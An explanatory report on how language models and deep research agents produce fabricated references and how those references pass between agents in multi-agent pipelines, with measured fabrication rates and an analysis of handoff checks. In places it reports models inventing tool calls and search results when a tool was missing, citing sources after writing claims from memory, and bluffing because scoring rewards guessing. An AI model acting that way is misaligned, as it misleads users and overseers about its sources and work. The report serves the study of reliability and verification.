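# How Fabricated References Spread When AI Agents Use Each Other's Outputs

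## What a fabricated reference is and how it passes between agents

A fabricated reference points to something that did not exist when a language model wrote the reference. It may be to a scientific paper, complete with authors and a journal, or to a court decision, a web page or a piece of software. Language models are the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their invented references have already reached courts and conference proceedings. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York attorney was sanctioned for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. In that case a person passed the references on, but developers now also connect models to one another, so the first reader of an invented reference may be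 a second model, which builds its own text on it.

### Identifiers and how to resolve them

In this report, a reference is any pointer to something outside the text. Many references contain an identifier, a string meant to pick out exactly one object, such as a DOI (the permanent number that publishers give to articles), a URL, or the name of a software package. Resolving an identifier means looking it up and getting back the object or record it names.

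A reader looks up a DOI by sending it to a network service, which returns current information about the work, typically a web location, according to the DOI Foundation's *Resolution*. If a publisher moves an article, it updates the record and the same DOI still works. The DOI Foundation's *Numbering* calls a DOI an "opaque string" because its characters carry no information about the work. Only the details that the registrant declared, such as the title and author names, identify the work. A well-formed DOI is therefore no evidence that a work exists. To check, somebody has to query the registry, the official list of identifiers, which for many scholarly DOIs is Crossref.

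Opening a URL takes two look-ups. The domain name system first turns the site's name into the numerical address of a host computer, a step that mEDRA, a DOI registration agency, compares with DOI resolution. The host then returns the page or an error code, such as 404 for "not found". Some error codes appear even when the page exists. Rao and colleagues set aside code 403, which often means only that a site blocks automated visitors. A check with a full browser found that 99.7% of the pages that had given a 403 error were live.

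Package names work differently, because looking one up and using it are usually the same step. When a programmer or a coding agent runs an install command, the installer sends the package name to a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and downloads whatever code is registered under it. Anyone can register an unused name, so a name that doesn't exist now may later install a stranger's code.

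### Five faults

Most researchers call these citations "hallucinated", a word that covers several kinds of error. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), which compared chatbots on medical questions from 20 reviews, distinguishes wrong details about a real paper, references that match no publication, and misattribution. It found wrong details in 232 of the 7,676 citations it matched to real studies, but only 23 citations that matched no publication. Counting both as "hallucinations" gives a total about eleven times as high as counting only the citations that matched no publication.

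Five faults need separate names. Three of the examples below come from *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), which classified 100 faulty citations that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The ministry page and the vitamin trial are illustrations.

- A fabricated reference. One paper cites "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", by John Smith and Jane Doe, in an IEEE journal that never published it.
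- A stale reference, which once worked. A report links to a ministry's statistics page, but the ministry deleted the page when it rebuilt its site.
- A real work with wrong details. A citation of MuSR, a genuine paper on testing models' reasoning, omits two authors, adds someone else and gives the wrong conference and year.
- A valid identifier that leads to a different work. A citation for "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" carries a working preprint number, which opens a real paper with another title and other authors.
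- A real work that does not support the claim. A report cites a genuine trial of vitamin D and bone density as proof that vitamin D relieves depression.

A dead link may be fabricated or just stale. Rao and colleagues try to tell the two apart with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They count a link as stale if the archive holds any past copy of the address, and as hallucinated if it holds none. The rule is practical, but it wrongly counts a link as hallucinated when a real page vanished before the archive saved a copy.

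Invented papers are hard to spot by eye because each part of the reference looks right and only the combination is wrong. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes genuine journal names attached to titles that appear in no index, and author lists that recombine surnames common in the field. The same study found titles that nearly paraphrase real ones, which are hard to tell apart from real papers cited with "wrong details". Its matching rule required a similarity of at least 0.85 to count a title as a known work, so a looser threshold would reclassify some inventions as misquotations.

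The pattern of wrong details can help distinguish a small error from a reference that has been swapped for another paper's. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) examined entries in BibTeX, a common file format for reference lists. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was also wrong in 98% of cases, which suggests that the model had supplied another paper's record. Titles were often wrong when the other details were right, mostly because of capitalization and formatting codes. A reader can still find the paper despite an error like this.

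A single citation can also combine several faults. Ansari classed four of the 100 citations mainly as valid identifiers attached to the wrong work, but recorded the same fault as a secondary feature in another 29. In one of these, the authors and title were invented but the preprint number was real. Ansari calls the effect "false verifiability". A reader who clicks the link finds a scholarly paper, so the citation seems valid.

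How strictly researchers draw these lines changes their totals. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for citation checkers, compare five fields of each citation with the published record and multiply the results:

S = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

Each term is 1 if the field matches the record and 0 if it does not, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints later published in a journal. A citation counts as fake if no record exists or if S = 0, so one wrong field is enough. The garbled MuSR citation is therefore as fake as the paper by Smith and Doe. This rule is reasonable for keeping a journal's reference lists clean, but it is too coarse for tracking what happens when agents build on a source that never existed, because a reader who corrects the MuSR entry still has a paper to read.

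Comparing the citation's details with the vitamin trial's record can't reveal that the trial was misused, because the details are all correct. Ansari acknowledges that GPTZero's method would miss such cases, so their absence from the 100 doesn't show that they are rare. Finding them requires reading the source to see whether it supports the claim, so checkers do this as well as checking whether the identifier resolves and leads to the work described.

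### Why references differ from other false statements

Checking whether a paper exists usually takes less effort than checking whether a number is correct. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. Both figures are plausible for a company of that size, and nobody can tell which is right without the accounts. A person or a short program can check for a paper by sending its DOI to a resolver or its title to an index, without any knowledge of the subject.

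A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because indexes have gaps and some genuine sources are in archives that no search engine covers. For this reason, GPTZero had human experts look at each citation its software flagged.

A reference also makes people less inclined to check. According to Ansari, citations show that earlier work exists and says what the author claims, let readers trace a finding to its data, and give credit. A citation therefore implies that somebody found a source and read it. Rao and colleagues note that users treat the links in a model's answer as evidence. At NeurIPS, three to five expert reviewers read each paper, and 53 papers with faulty citations still got through. One of those citations gave its author as "Firstname Lastname". Checking it would have taken seconds, but apparently nobody was responsible for doing so.

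### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools such as web search or a code runner. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. A context is the text a model can read as it writes. The model's only other source of information is what it learned in training.

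In a pipeline, each agent works from the output of earlier agents. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Upstream means earlier in the pipeline, and downstream means later. In some systems, a lead agent sends out subagents and collects their reports, and each report is also a handoff.

Agents typically hand each other a short text, and developers have good reason to keep it short. In a customer-service example from Anthropic, looking up an order produces more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of purchase history, of which the main agent needs 50 to 100. Passing on only a summary keeps irrelevant material out of the main agent's context. But Anthropic also warns that when teams split a job by type of work, each handoff loses context, as in a game of telephone. In a research pipeline, the discarded material can include the search log, which records the queries,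 the pages opened and the searches that found nothing.

Common tools are built to pass on only part of an agent's work. LangChain, which publishes widely used software for building agents, warns developers that a supervising agent sees only a subagent's final output, and that subagents commonly leave the results of their tool calls out of it. In the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, an agent used as a tool by another receives one string of text and returns its last message, according to the institute's *Multi Agent*. Messages in OpenAI's multi-agent service have four parts: a message type, a task name, a sender and a text payload. An agent can write its sources into the payload, but the format has no field for them or for a record of what anyone checked.

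Agents that belong to different organisations may share even less. The A2A protocol is a standard for communication between agents. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents agents' ability to cooperate without revealing their internal memory, their logic or how their tools work as a privacy benefit. A downstream agent would have to separately request the record of how an upstream agent found a paper.

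Passing only text is a default, however, and developers can change it. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes an arrangement in which one agent takes over a conversation from another and by default receives the entire history. The second agent could then notice that a search had returned nothing, unless the developer had applied the ready-made filter that removes tool calls. In the pipeline Singh and Pawar built, and under many default settings, each agent gets only its predecessor's text, with no record of origin, no confidence scores and no access to source documents. They write this about sequential pipelines in general, but it is not true of every system in use.

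In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed short factual claims through a chain of five agents. Each agent was a fresh model call with no memory of earlier ones, and each was asked to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. The agents were deliberately given no evidence to check the claims against. Cao and Dou point out that in such a chain it becomes hard to tell which statements a later agent inherited and which it added. They compared this chain with one in which every claim travelled with its provenance (its support status, source, evidence and history). They tested general claims, not references, so applying their point to references is an inference, though a modest one, since a citation in a summary is text like the rest.

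### A running example

Singh and Pawar's pipeline has a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. In their Boeing illustration, the analyst calculates a cost increase from the false figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chains. The reviewer, which has no source documents, judges the result well reasoned and approves it. In the example below, a reference passes between agents in the same way. A company asks four agents for a report on whether to install plant walls in its offices. One of them, the searcher, supplies a paper that does not exist. Its authors, title, DOI and finding are invented for this illustration.

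| Agent | Text handed on | What a reader could still look up |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Hallworth and Iyer (2021), "Plant Walls and Staff Absence in Open-Plan Offices", DOI 10.0000/invented-417: sick days fell by 18%. | Authors, year, title and DOI |
| Analyst | Hallworth and Iyer (2021) found an 18% fall in sick days; for 500 staff with six sick days each, that is 540 days a year. | Authors and year |
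| Writer | A 2021 study suggests that plant walls could save the company about 540 working days a year. | Year and subject |
| Reviewer | Research shows that plant walls would save the company about 540 working days a year. | Nothing specific |

Nobody in this pipeline lies or disobeys instructions. The analyst correctly calculates that 18% of 3,000 days is 540. The writer shortens a citation, as writers of business reports do, and the reviewer, tidying the prose, turns a cautious sentence into a firm one. Trying to resolve the DOI at the first handoff would have exposed the problem. By the third, a checker would have to search the office studies of 2021 and could never be sure of having seen them all, and the final sentence doesn't identify any study to look for.

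Plant walls may still reduce sick leave, since a fabricated reference does not make the claim attached to it false. But no agent in the pipeline found evidence for the claim, and the company's managers read a sentence implying that one did.

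## How models and research agents come to produce references that do not exist

The searcher in the plant-wall example may have written the reference to Hallworth and Iyer's paper from memory, or it may have written it after running a search, even though it appeared in none of the results. Fabrication is much more common when a model works from memory, but it also happens in systems that search the web for every answer.

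### Writing a reference from memory

A language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and whatever it retains about a paper is a by-product of that training. When someone asks it for a source, it has no list of papers to consult, so it writes the reference as it writes everything else, one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far.

A model might generate the reference to the plant-wall paper one part at a time. The request is about plants and sick leave in offices, so the model combines those words into a typical title. It then adds two surnames, a recent year and a DOI. The DOI starts with "10." and a publisher's prefix, which follow a pattern, but its last characters are arbitrary. The model generates each part to fit the earlier ones, so an invented title gets suitable authors, and it never checks the result against a register of real papers.

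The same process reproduces a famous paper correctly, because its title, authors and journal have appeared together many times in the training text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a paper's citation count as a rough guide to how likely a model is to garble it, and describes cases where similar papers interfere with each other. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* summarises work by Niimi (2025), who found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the citation count. This means that going from 10 citations to 100 improves accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

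Models recall some parts of a reference less reliably than others. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Among answers whose title and identifier led to the same real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented, probably because other papers usually mention a work by its first author and "et al.", so the remaining names appear less often. Models can also attach the wrong identifier to a real title. One gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and cardiovascular disease with the record number of a paper on orthodontics.

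Models also tend to invent a new paper each time instead of repeating an old invention. Fifty of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference in print, but the models' answers had little in common with those references. The titles had a mean similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. Agrawal and colleagues (2024), cited by Rao and colleagues, found that models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had invented but accurately recalled who wrote real papers. Asking a model twice can therefore expose some inventions, but a model writing a single answer doesn't make that comparison.

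### Why models answer instead of declining

A model could avoid making up a reference by replying that it doesn't know a suitable paper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of why models often don't.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Their sorting test contains valid statements and random plausible errors in equal parts, and they prove that

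err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test statements that the same model misclassifies when its probabilities are used to sort valid statements from erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is normally small after pretraining. When plausible errors far outnumber valid statements, the last two terms are close to zero, and the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting.

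Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler bound for these facts, which is that the error rate should be at least the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays occur exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their examples don't include references, but the last characters of a DOI and the names of a paper's co-authors are arbitrary in much the same sense, and many papers are rarely cited. The bound applies before developers train the model further, and only to a model that answers, since one that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors.

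In the second part of the explanation, Kalai and colleagues argue that this further training produces models that bluff, because developers optimise them for the usual tests. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while a blank scores zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the average score. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score p − (1 − p) on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when p exceeded one half.

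Topaz and colleagues' results on declining fit this account, since 24 of their 26 models declined fewer than 3% of requests. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1% and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses. But it fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0% of its responses. Opus 4.8's overall rate was therefore low largely because it declined so often. Declining still helps in a pipeline, because the next agent can't build on a reference that the search agent never supplied.

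The format of a request can also leave a model no way to decline. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, the instructions required structured output with no explanations, which in effect ruled out "I don't know". Such constraints encourage models to invent plausible entries. A developer creates the same pressure by requiring the searcher to fill in a source field for every finding.

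### Writing a reference from search results

A model with a search tool takes more steps. It writes a query, and the tool returns titles, web addresses and short extracts. The model may open some of the pages, which adds their text to its context. It then drafts a claim and attaches a reference. A deep research agent repeats this cycle many times to investigate a question and write a long report, so the address it needs may be far back in its context by the time it writes.

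The way a system fills in its references determines whether an invented URL can get into the report. WebGPT, an early browsing system from OpenAI, collected its references from pages it had visited. Rao and colleagues point out that such a system can't fabricate a URL. Other systems may let the model write the URL as ordinary text, and the model can then write one from memory even when the right page is in its context.

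A model may also write the claim itself from memory. Wallat and colleagues (2024), also cited by Rao and colleagues, estimated that up to 57% of the citations in search-based answers were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model wrote the claim from memory and then cited a document that seemed to match. Some models have also made up the search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when a tool was unavailable, earlier models often wrote out calls and results as if it had run, whereas Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool. Invented search results would be especially misleading in a pipeline because their references would look as if somebody had retrieved them.

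*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested how much models still rely on memory when they can search. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash received the title and first author of 931 real papers and had to produce full bibliographic entries. The models searched in 97.4% of cases. They got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new for the models to have learned. The paper interprets this drop as a sign of heavy reliance on memory, but part of it is probably due to search engines also covering new papers less well. GPT-5's training predated the AI papers from both years, yet its accuracy on them fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, a drop the paper attributes to search indexing.

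The models in that test started from a real title that they could search for. They got 50.9% of entries completely right, and most of their errors were missing or partly correct details. Of all the details, 10.1% were missing and only 1.8% were outright inventions. A request to find some paper that supports a point, like the one the searcher received, is riskier.

Rao and colleagues suggest that deep research agents may also invent web addresses by blending the patterns of real ones when they combine material from many pages. For instance, if several pages on a ministry's site have addresses that end in a topic and a year, the agent might write one with the right topic and a year for which no page exists. Rao and colleagues say they can't verify this hypothesis without access to the systems' internal workings. Someone with the logs could test it by comparing each invented address with those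 the agent had retrieved.

### Fabrication rates from 2023 to 2025

The first studies, several of which Rao and colleagues summarise, mostly asked chatbots for references without giving them a search tool, and found very high rates of fabrication. Walters and Wilder (2023) asked for literature reviews on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Chelli and colleagues (2024) studied medical reviews and found rates from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Google's Bard. GPT-4's rate differed by about ten percentage points between the two studies, so the rate depends on the task as well as the model.

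Tools built to search the literature did better from the start. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, 2024) tested six chatbots on ten medical prompts, asked for ten references each time, and scored the references for errors in their details and for relevance. ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing scored 11, the worst result, while the research tools Elicit and SciSpace scored 1. Bing's score suggests that access to a search engine was not enough by itself to make a chatbot's references reliable.

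By the end of this period, fabrication rates in ordinary requests for literature were lower. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) found that about 12% of citations from GPT-4o were fabricated, 16% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21% from Llama 4 Maverick. With only some 50 citations per model, those differences could easily be due to chance.

### Invented links in systems that search

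Rao and colleagues ran the largest test of links from systems with search, using two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and its creators had already collected reports from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analysed the reports from two deep research agents and eight models that answer after a single query with search. They give a total of 53,090 URLs for DRBench, but the counts for these ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number presumably includes other systems in the benchmark.

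They requested each address automatically and sorted the dead links into stale and fabricated ones by looking for archived copies in the Wayback Machine.

| System | URLs | Not resolving | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
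| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

These results give the headline ranges of 3 to 13% of links fabricated and 5 to 18% not resolving. A link in the stale column suggests that the system found a real page through an outdated search index. Four OpenAI models had no stale links among roughly 110 dead ones. This is consistent with the models writing addresses without using search results, though Rao and colleagues could not confirm it.

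Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research agents fabricate links more often than simpler search systems, with a pooled rate of 10.7% against 4.8%. That comparison rests mostly on Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the links in the deep research pool and about 91% of the fabricated ones. Gemini's agent did worse than Google's simpler search models, but OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than all four OpenAI search models in the table and better than the pooled rate for search models. These results therefore don't support a general rule about deep research agents. The reported p-value (below 10⁻⁵¹) doesn't strengthen the conclusion, because the test treats every link as independent, and Gemini's 11,309 links came from only 100 reports.

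Rao and colleagues may overcount fabricated references, although they call their fabrication rates conservative lower bounds. Their method counts a real page as fabricated if the archive never copied it, as they acknowledge in a footnote. It also treats timeouts and failed connections as dead links. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which examined failed retrievals on the same benchmark, lists slow networks and rate limits among the causes. When Rao and colleagues used a full browser to open 65 addresses that had failed with connection errors, 52.3% were not dead.

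Other errors can make the published rates too low. Some sites answer every request with a valid page, so an invented address can appear live, and the archive may hold a copy of such a page. Rao and colleagues also give their omission of 403 errors as a reason to think their rates are too low, but nearly all of those pages were live, so the omission can hide very few invented addresses. The true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

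The second set of questions, ExpertQA, comes from specialists in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put these questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 and collected 168,021 URLs, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was lowest in business (5.4%) and architecture (5.5%) and highest in theology (11.4%) and classical studies (11.1%). The differences between fields were larger within a single model. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine, where GPT-5.1's was 7.1% and Gemini's was 5.3%.

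Rao and colleagues took the ExpertQA links from the data that the search tools returned, so most of the dead ones were probably real pages that had moved or disappeared. Their explanation for medicine, that health organisations often revise and relocate their pages, also points to link rot. The dead-link rates should therefore not be read as rates of invention. Linardon and colleagues (2025), whom Rao and colleagues cite, provide better evidence of how invention varies by subject. They found that 28 to 29% of citations were fabricated for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, but only 6% for major depression, about which researchers have published far more.

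### Models of 2026

Newer models still invent many references when they work from memory. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released from March 2023 to May 2026 and found that 55.4% of 24,518 responses named no paper in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. In every family with models of different sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references, and Ministral 3B fabricated references in 98.4% of its responses. A developer who gives the searcher's job to a small, cheap model without search should expect most of its references to be invented.

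The test may have been harder than ordinary use. It required one complete reference for a specific passage, and in 50 of the 69 passages the original reference had never existed, so there may have been no obvious paper to recall. This could help explain a much more favourable result from Stanford, which Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"). The Stanford researchers took 50 well-known quirks of language models, repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, and found that the newest models almost never invented references. Both findings can be true if invention has become rare on familiar prompts but remains common when a model has to find a source for an obscure point.

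The rates are lower when models can search. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with the same kind of search agent on 130 research questions, some from DRBench. For the 11 commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 94.1% and 100% of links worked. The failures include paywalls, blocked visits and stale pages, so invented addresses probably made up well under 6% of these models' links. For two of the three open-source models, 16% and 19% of links failed.

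Rates of outright fabrication were also low in smaller samples of scholarly references. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 references from literature reviews by three mid-2025 AI systems. Gemini fabricated 21 of its 306, ChatGPT-4o one of 196 and ChatGPT Deep Research none of 139. Another 399 of the 641 had wrong details but included a working DOI or link to the real paper. The newer ChatGPT Pro 5.5 made no errors in 40 references on a single project, but a sample that small is still compatible with a fabrication rate of up to about 7%.

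System cards, in which developers publish test results for new models, are less helpful here. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes tests of factual hallucinations and false premises. On one set of short factual questions, Mythos Preview answered 70.2% correctly, compared with about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Better recall should also reduce invented references, but a score on factual questions can't be converted into a fabrication rate.

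No study in this group ran the same models on the same requests with and without search, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement comes from search. Still, the gap between about a third of references and a few per cent of links is too large for differences in method alone to explain. Even with search, models often cite pages that don't support the claim. In tests of commercial models by Onweller and colleagues, the cited page supported between 38.9% and 76.8% of claims, depending on the model. A downstream agent that receives a reference from a good search system in 2026 is therefore much more likely to get a real page that doesn't support the claim than a page that never existed.

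### Why more citations do not make a report more reliable

Each added citation raises the chance that a report contains a fabricated one, even though a long list of sources makes the work look thorough. If 3.5% of an agent's links are fabricated and the errors are independent, a report with 10 links has a 30% chance of containing at least one fabricated link. With 41 links, about the average for OpenAI's deep research agent, the chance is 77%. Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per report with a 13.3% fabrication rate, or about 15 fabricated links per report.

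Rao and colleagues found no sign that systems that wrote longer lists were more careful with each entry. On ExpertQA, GPT-5.1 returned 46.4 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 10.7, and GPT-5.1's rate of dead links was twice as high. The rate didn't always rise with the number of links, since Claude returned 28.3 per question and had the highest rate of the three. Reading more sources didn't guarantee accuracy in the BibTeX test. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and got 81.4% of the details right, while Gemini 3 Flash consulted eight and got 88.9%.

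Onweller and colleagues tested how more searching affects the same model's citations by changing the maximum number of tool calls. The cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of two calls, 45.9% with ten, and 16.7% with 150. The share for Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. At least 92% of the links worked at every setting, so a check for dead links would have missed the decline.

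Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages as the material accumulates. Their scoring may exaggerate the effect. They apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a long report with few citations could lose marks for sentences the source was never meant to support. A language model also judged whether each page supported the claim, although people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions to calibrate it. Even so, scoring probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5.4's fall of 62 percentage points, and neither model improved on its two-call score when allowed to search more.

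## What happens to a false reference at each handoff

Once the searcher in the plant-wall example has supplied a paper that doesn't exist, each later agent may remove the reference, copy it, or keep the claim without it. No one appears to have published an experiment that measures how many fabricated references put into a pipeline come out at the other end. The closest measurements concern false numbers and general factual claims, and they seem at first to conflict. One group found that errors became harder to detect from agent to agent, while another found that the amount of error fell.

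### False figures in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar ran the more detailed of these tests and presented it in 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The Boeing illustration comes from their pipeline, in which all four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researcher agent took its figures from company filings, and the writer agent produced 300 to 500 words of prose. The questions came from FinanceBench, which has 150 questions about real filings, with answers by experts. Singh and Pawar used 140 of them, leaving out ten that had no figure to falsify.

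Each time the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three figures in its text, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The remaining agents then worked from the altered text as usual.

Singh and Pawar used two methods to check for the errors after every stage. They told a judge model, GPT-4o, to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims, without giving it the correct answers. They also ran a simple program that compared the figures in the text with the correct ones, allowing a 1% difference.

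| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first handoff, where the analyst turned raw figures into derived ones. Finding the false figure behind "an 8.3% increase" means working backwards to the number it came from. The reviewer had little effect because it mostly edited. Neither method found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final text.

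Part of this fall may have a harmless cause. If the writer leaves out a false figure, no judge can flag it, but it can't mislead anyone either. Singh and Pawar don't report how many false figures remained in the text at each stage of this experiment. In a later run with another model and no checks, more than a third of the false figures had disappeared by the final report. Singh and Pawar also don't report how many correct figures the judge wrongly flagged. They write that every error was detectable at the first stage, but both methods missed 2.3% there. Their data show only that each error was found at some stage.

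When given the researcher's text, the models acting as judges found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the fabrications. All four models whose results Singh and Pawar break down by type did worse on dollar amounts, such as Boeing's costs, than on percentages. Singh and Pawar project that even Qwen's rate would drop to between 60 and 65% by the last stage, but they did not test it there.

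### Early checks and late checks

In a third experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied where the check ran. They tested the pipeline with no checks, with one number-matching check after the reviewer, and with the same check at each of the three handoffs. When a handoff check found a false figure, it marked the figure as refuted and added an instruction for the next agent to use a corrected one.

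| | No check | End check | Handoff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no inserted error left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". The handoff checks clearly worked, but the comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the end check could only report errors. There was no later agent to correct the text, and the pipeline did not send the report back, so the company would have received the same report without the check. The difference of 2.3 points between no check and the end check must therefore be variation between runs.

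Handoff checks may lower report quality less than Singh and Pawar think. They attribute the drop in quality score from 4.44 to 3.93 to gaps that the checks left in the reports. Only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct figure, but in 87 of them the next agent dropped the false figure without adding the right one. However, the two pipelines that corrected nothing differed by 0.28 points, and the pipeline with handoff checks scored only 0.23 below the one with no checks.

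A fairer test would let the end check correct the report too. In the first experiment, number matching found 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's text and still found 67.1% in the reviewer's, so early checks would probably still do better, but by less than the 42 points in the table.

The checks also had the correct figures to compare against. Few real pipelines would have them, because a company that already had the right answers would have little need for a researcher agent to find them.

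#### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar propose a formula for the chance that an error gets past every check. They write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the shares of errors that escape the first, second and third checks, which caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors respectively. Then

P = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

On this calculation, 10.6% of errors escape and at least one check catches the other 89.4%. The measured share was 76.9%.

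The formula fails because it treats the checks as independent. The first check missed about 85 of the 346 errors. Independent later checks would have caught about 48 of those, but the actual ones caught about five. All three checks ran the same program, so they were all likely to miss a figure in a form it couldn't match, such as 71200 in place of $71.2 billion. The correct calculation multiplies the 24.6% of errors that the first check missed by the share of those that the other two also missed, about 94%, which gives 23.1%.

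Singh and Pawar compare their predicted 10.6% with the 16.2% of false figures left in the final reports, but these are different quantities. With no checks, every s would equal 1 and the formula would predict that all the errors survive, but 39.3% disappeared without any check. The formula overestimates how well the checks work and ignores what the agents leave out. These two mistakes partly offset each other, which helps to explain why the prediction looks fairly close.

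They also take the third check's low rate as proof that nearly 90% of errors can't be recovered once a writer has worked them into prose, but only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text when that check ran. Of the false figures present at each check, the three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43%. The third did worse, but many of the errors left by then were ones the same program had already missed.

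Their advice to put the first check at the first handoff still holds, because that check alone caught nearly as many false references as all three together. A developer who can add a second check would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from repeating the first.

### A chain in which the error score fell

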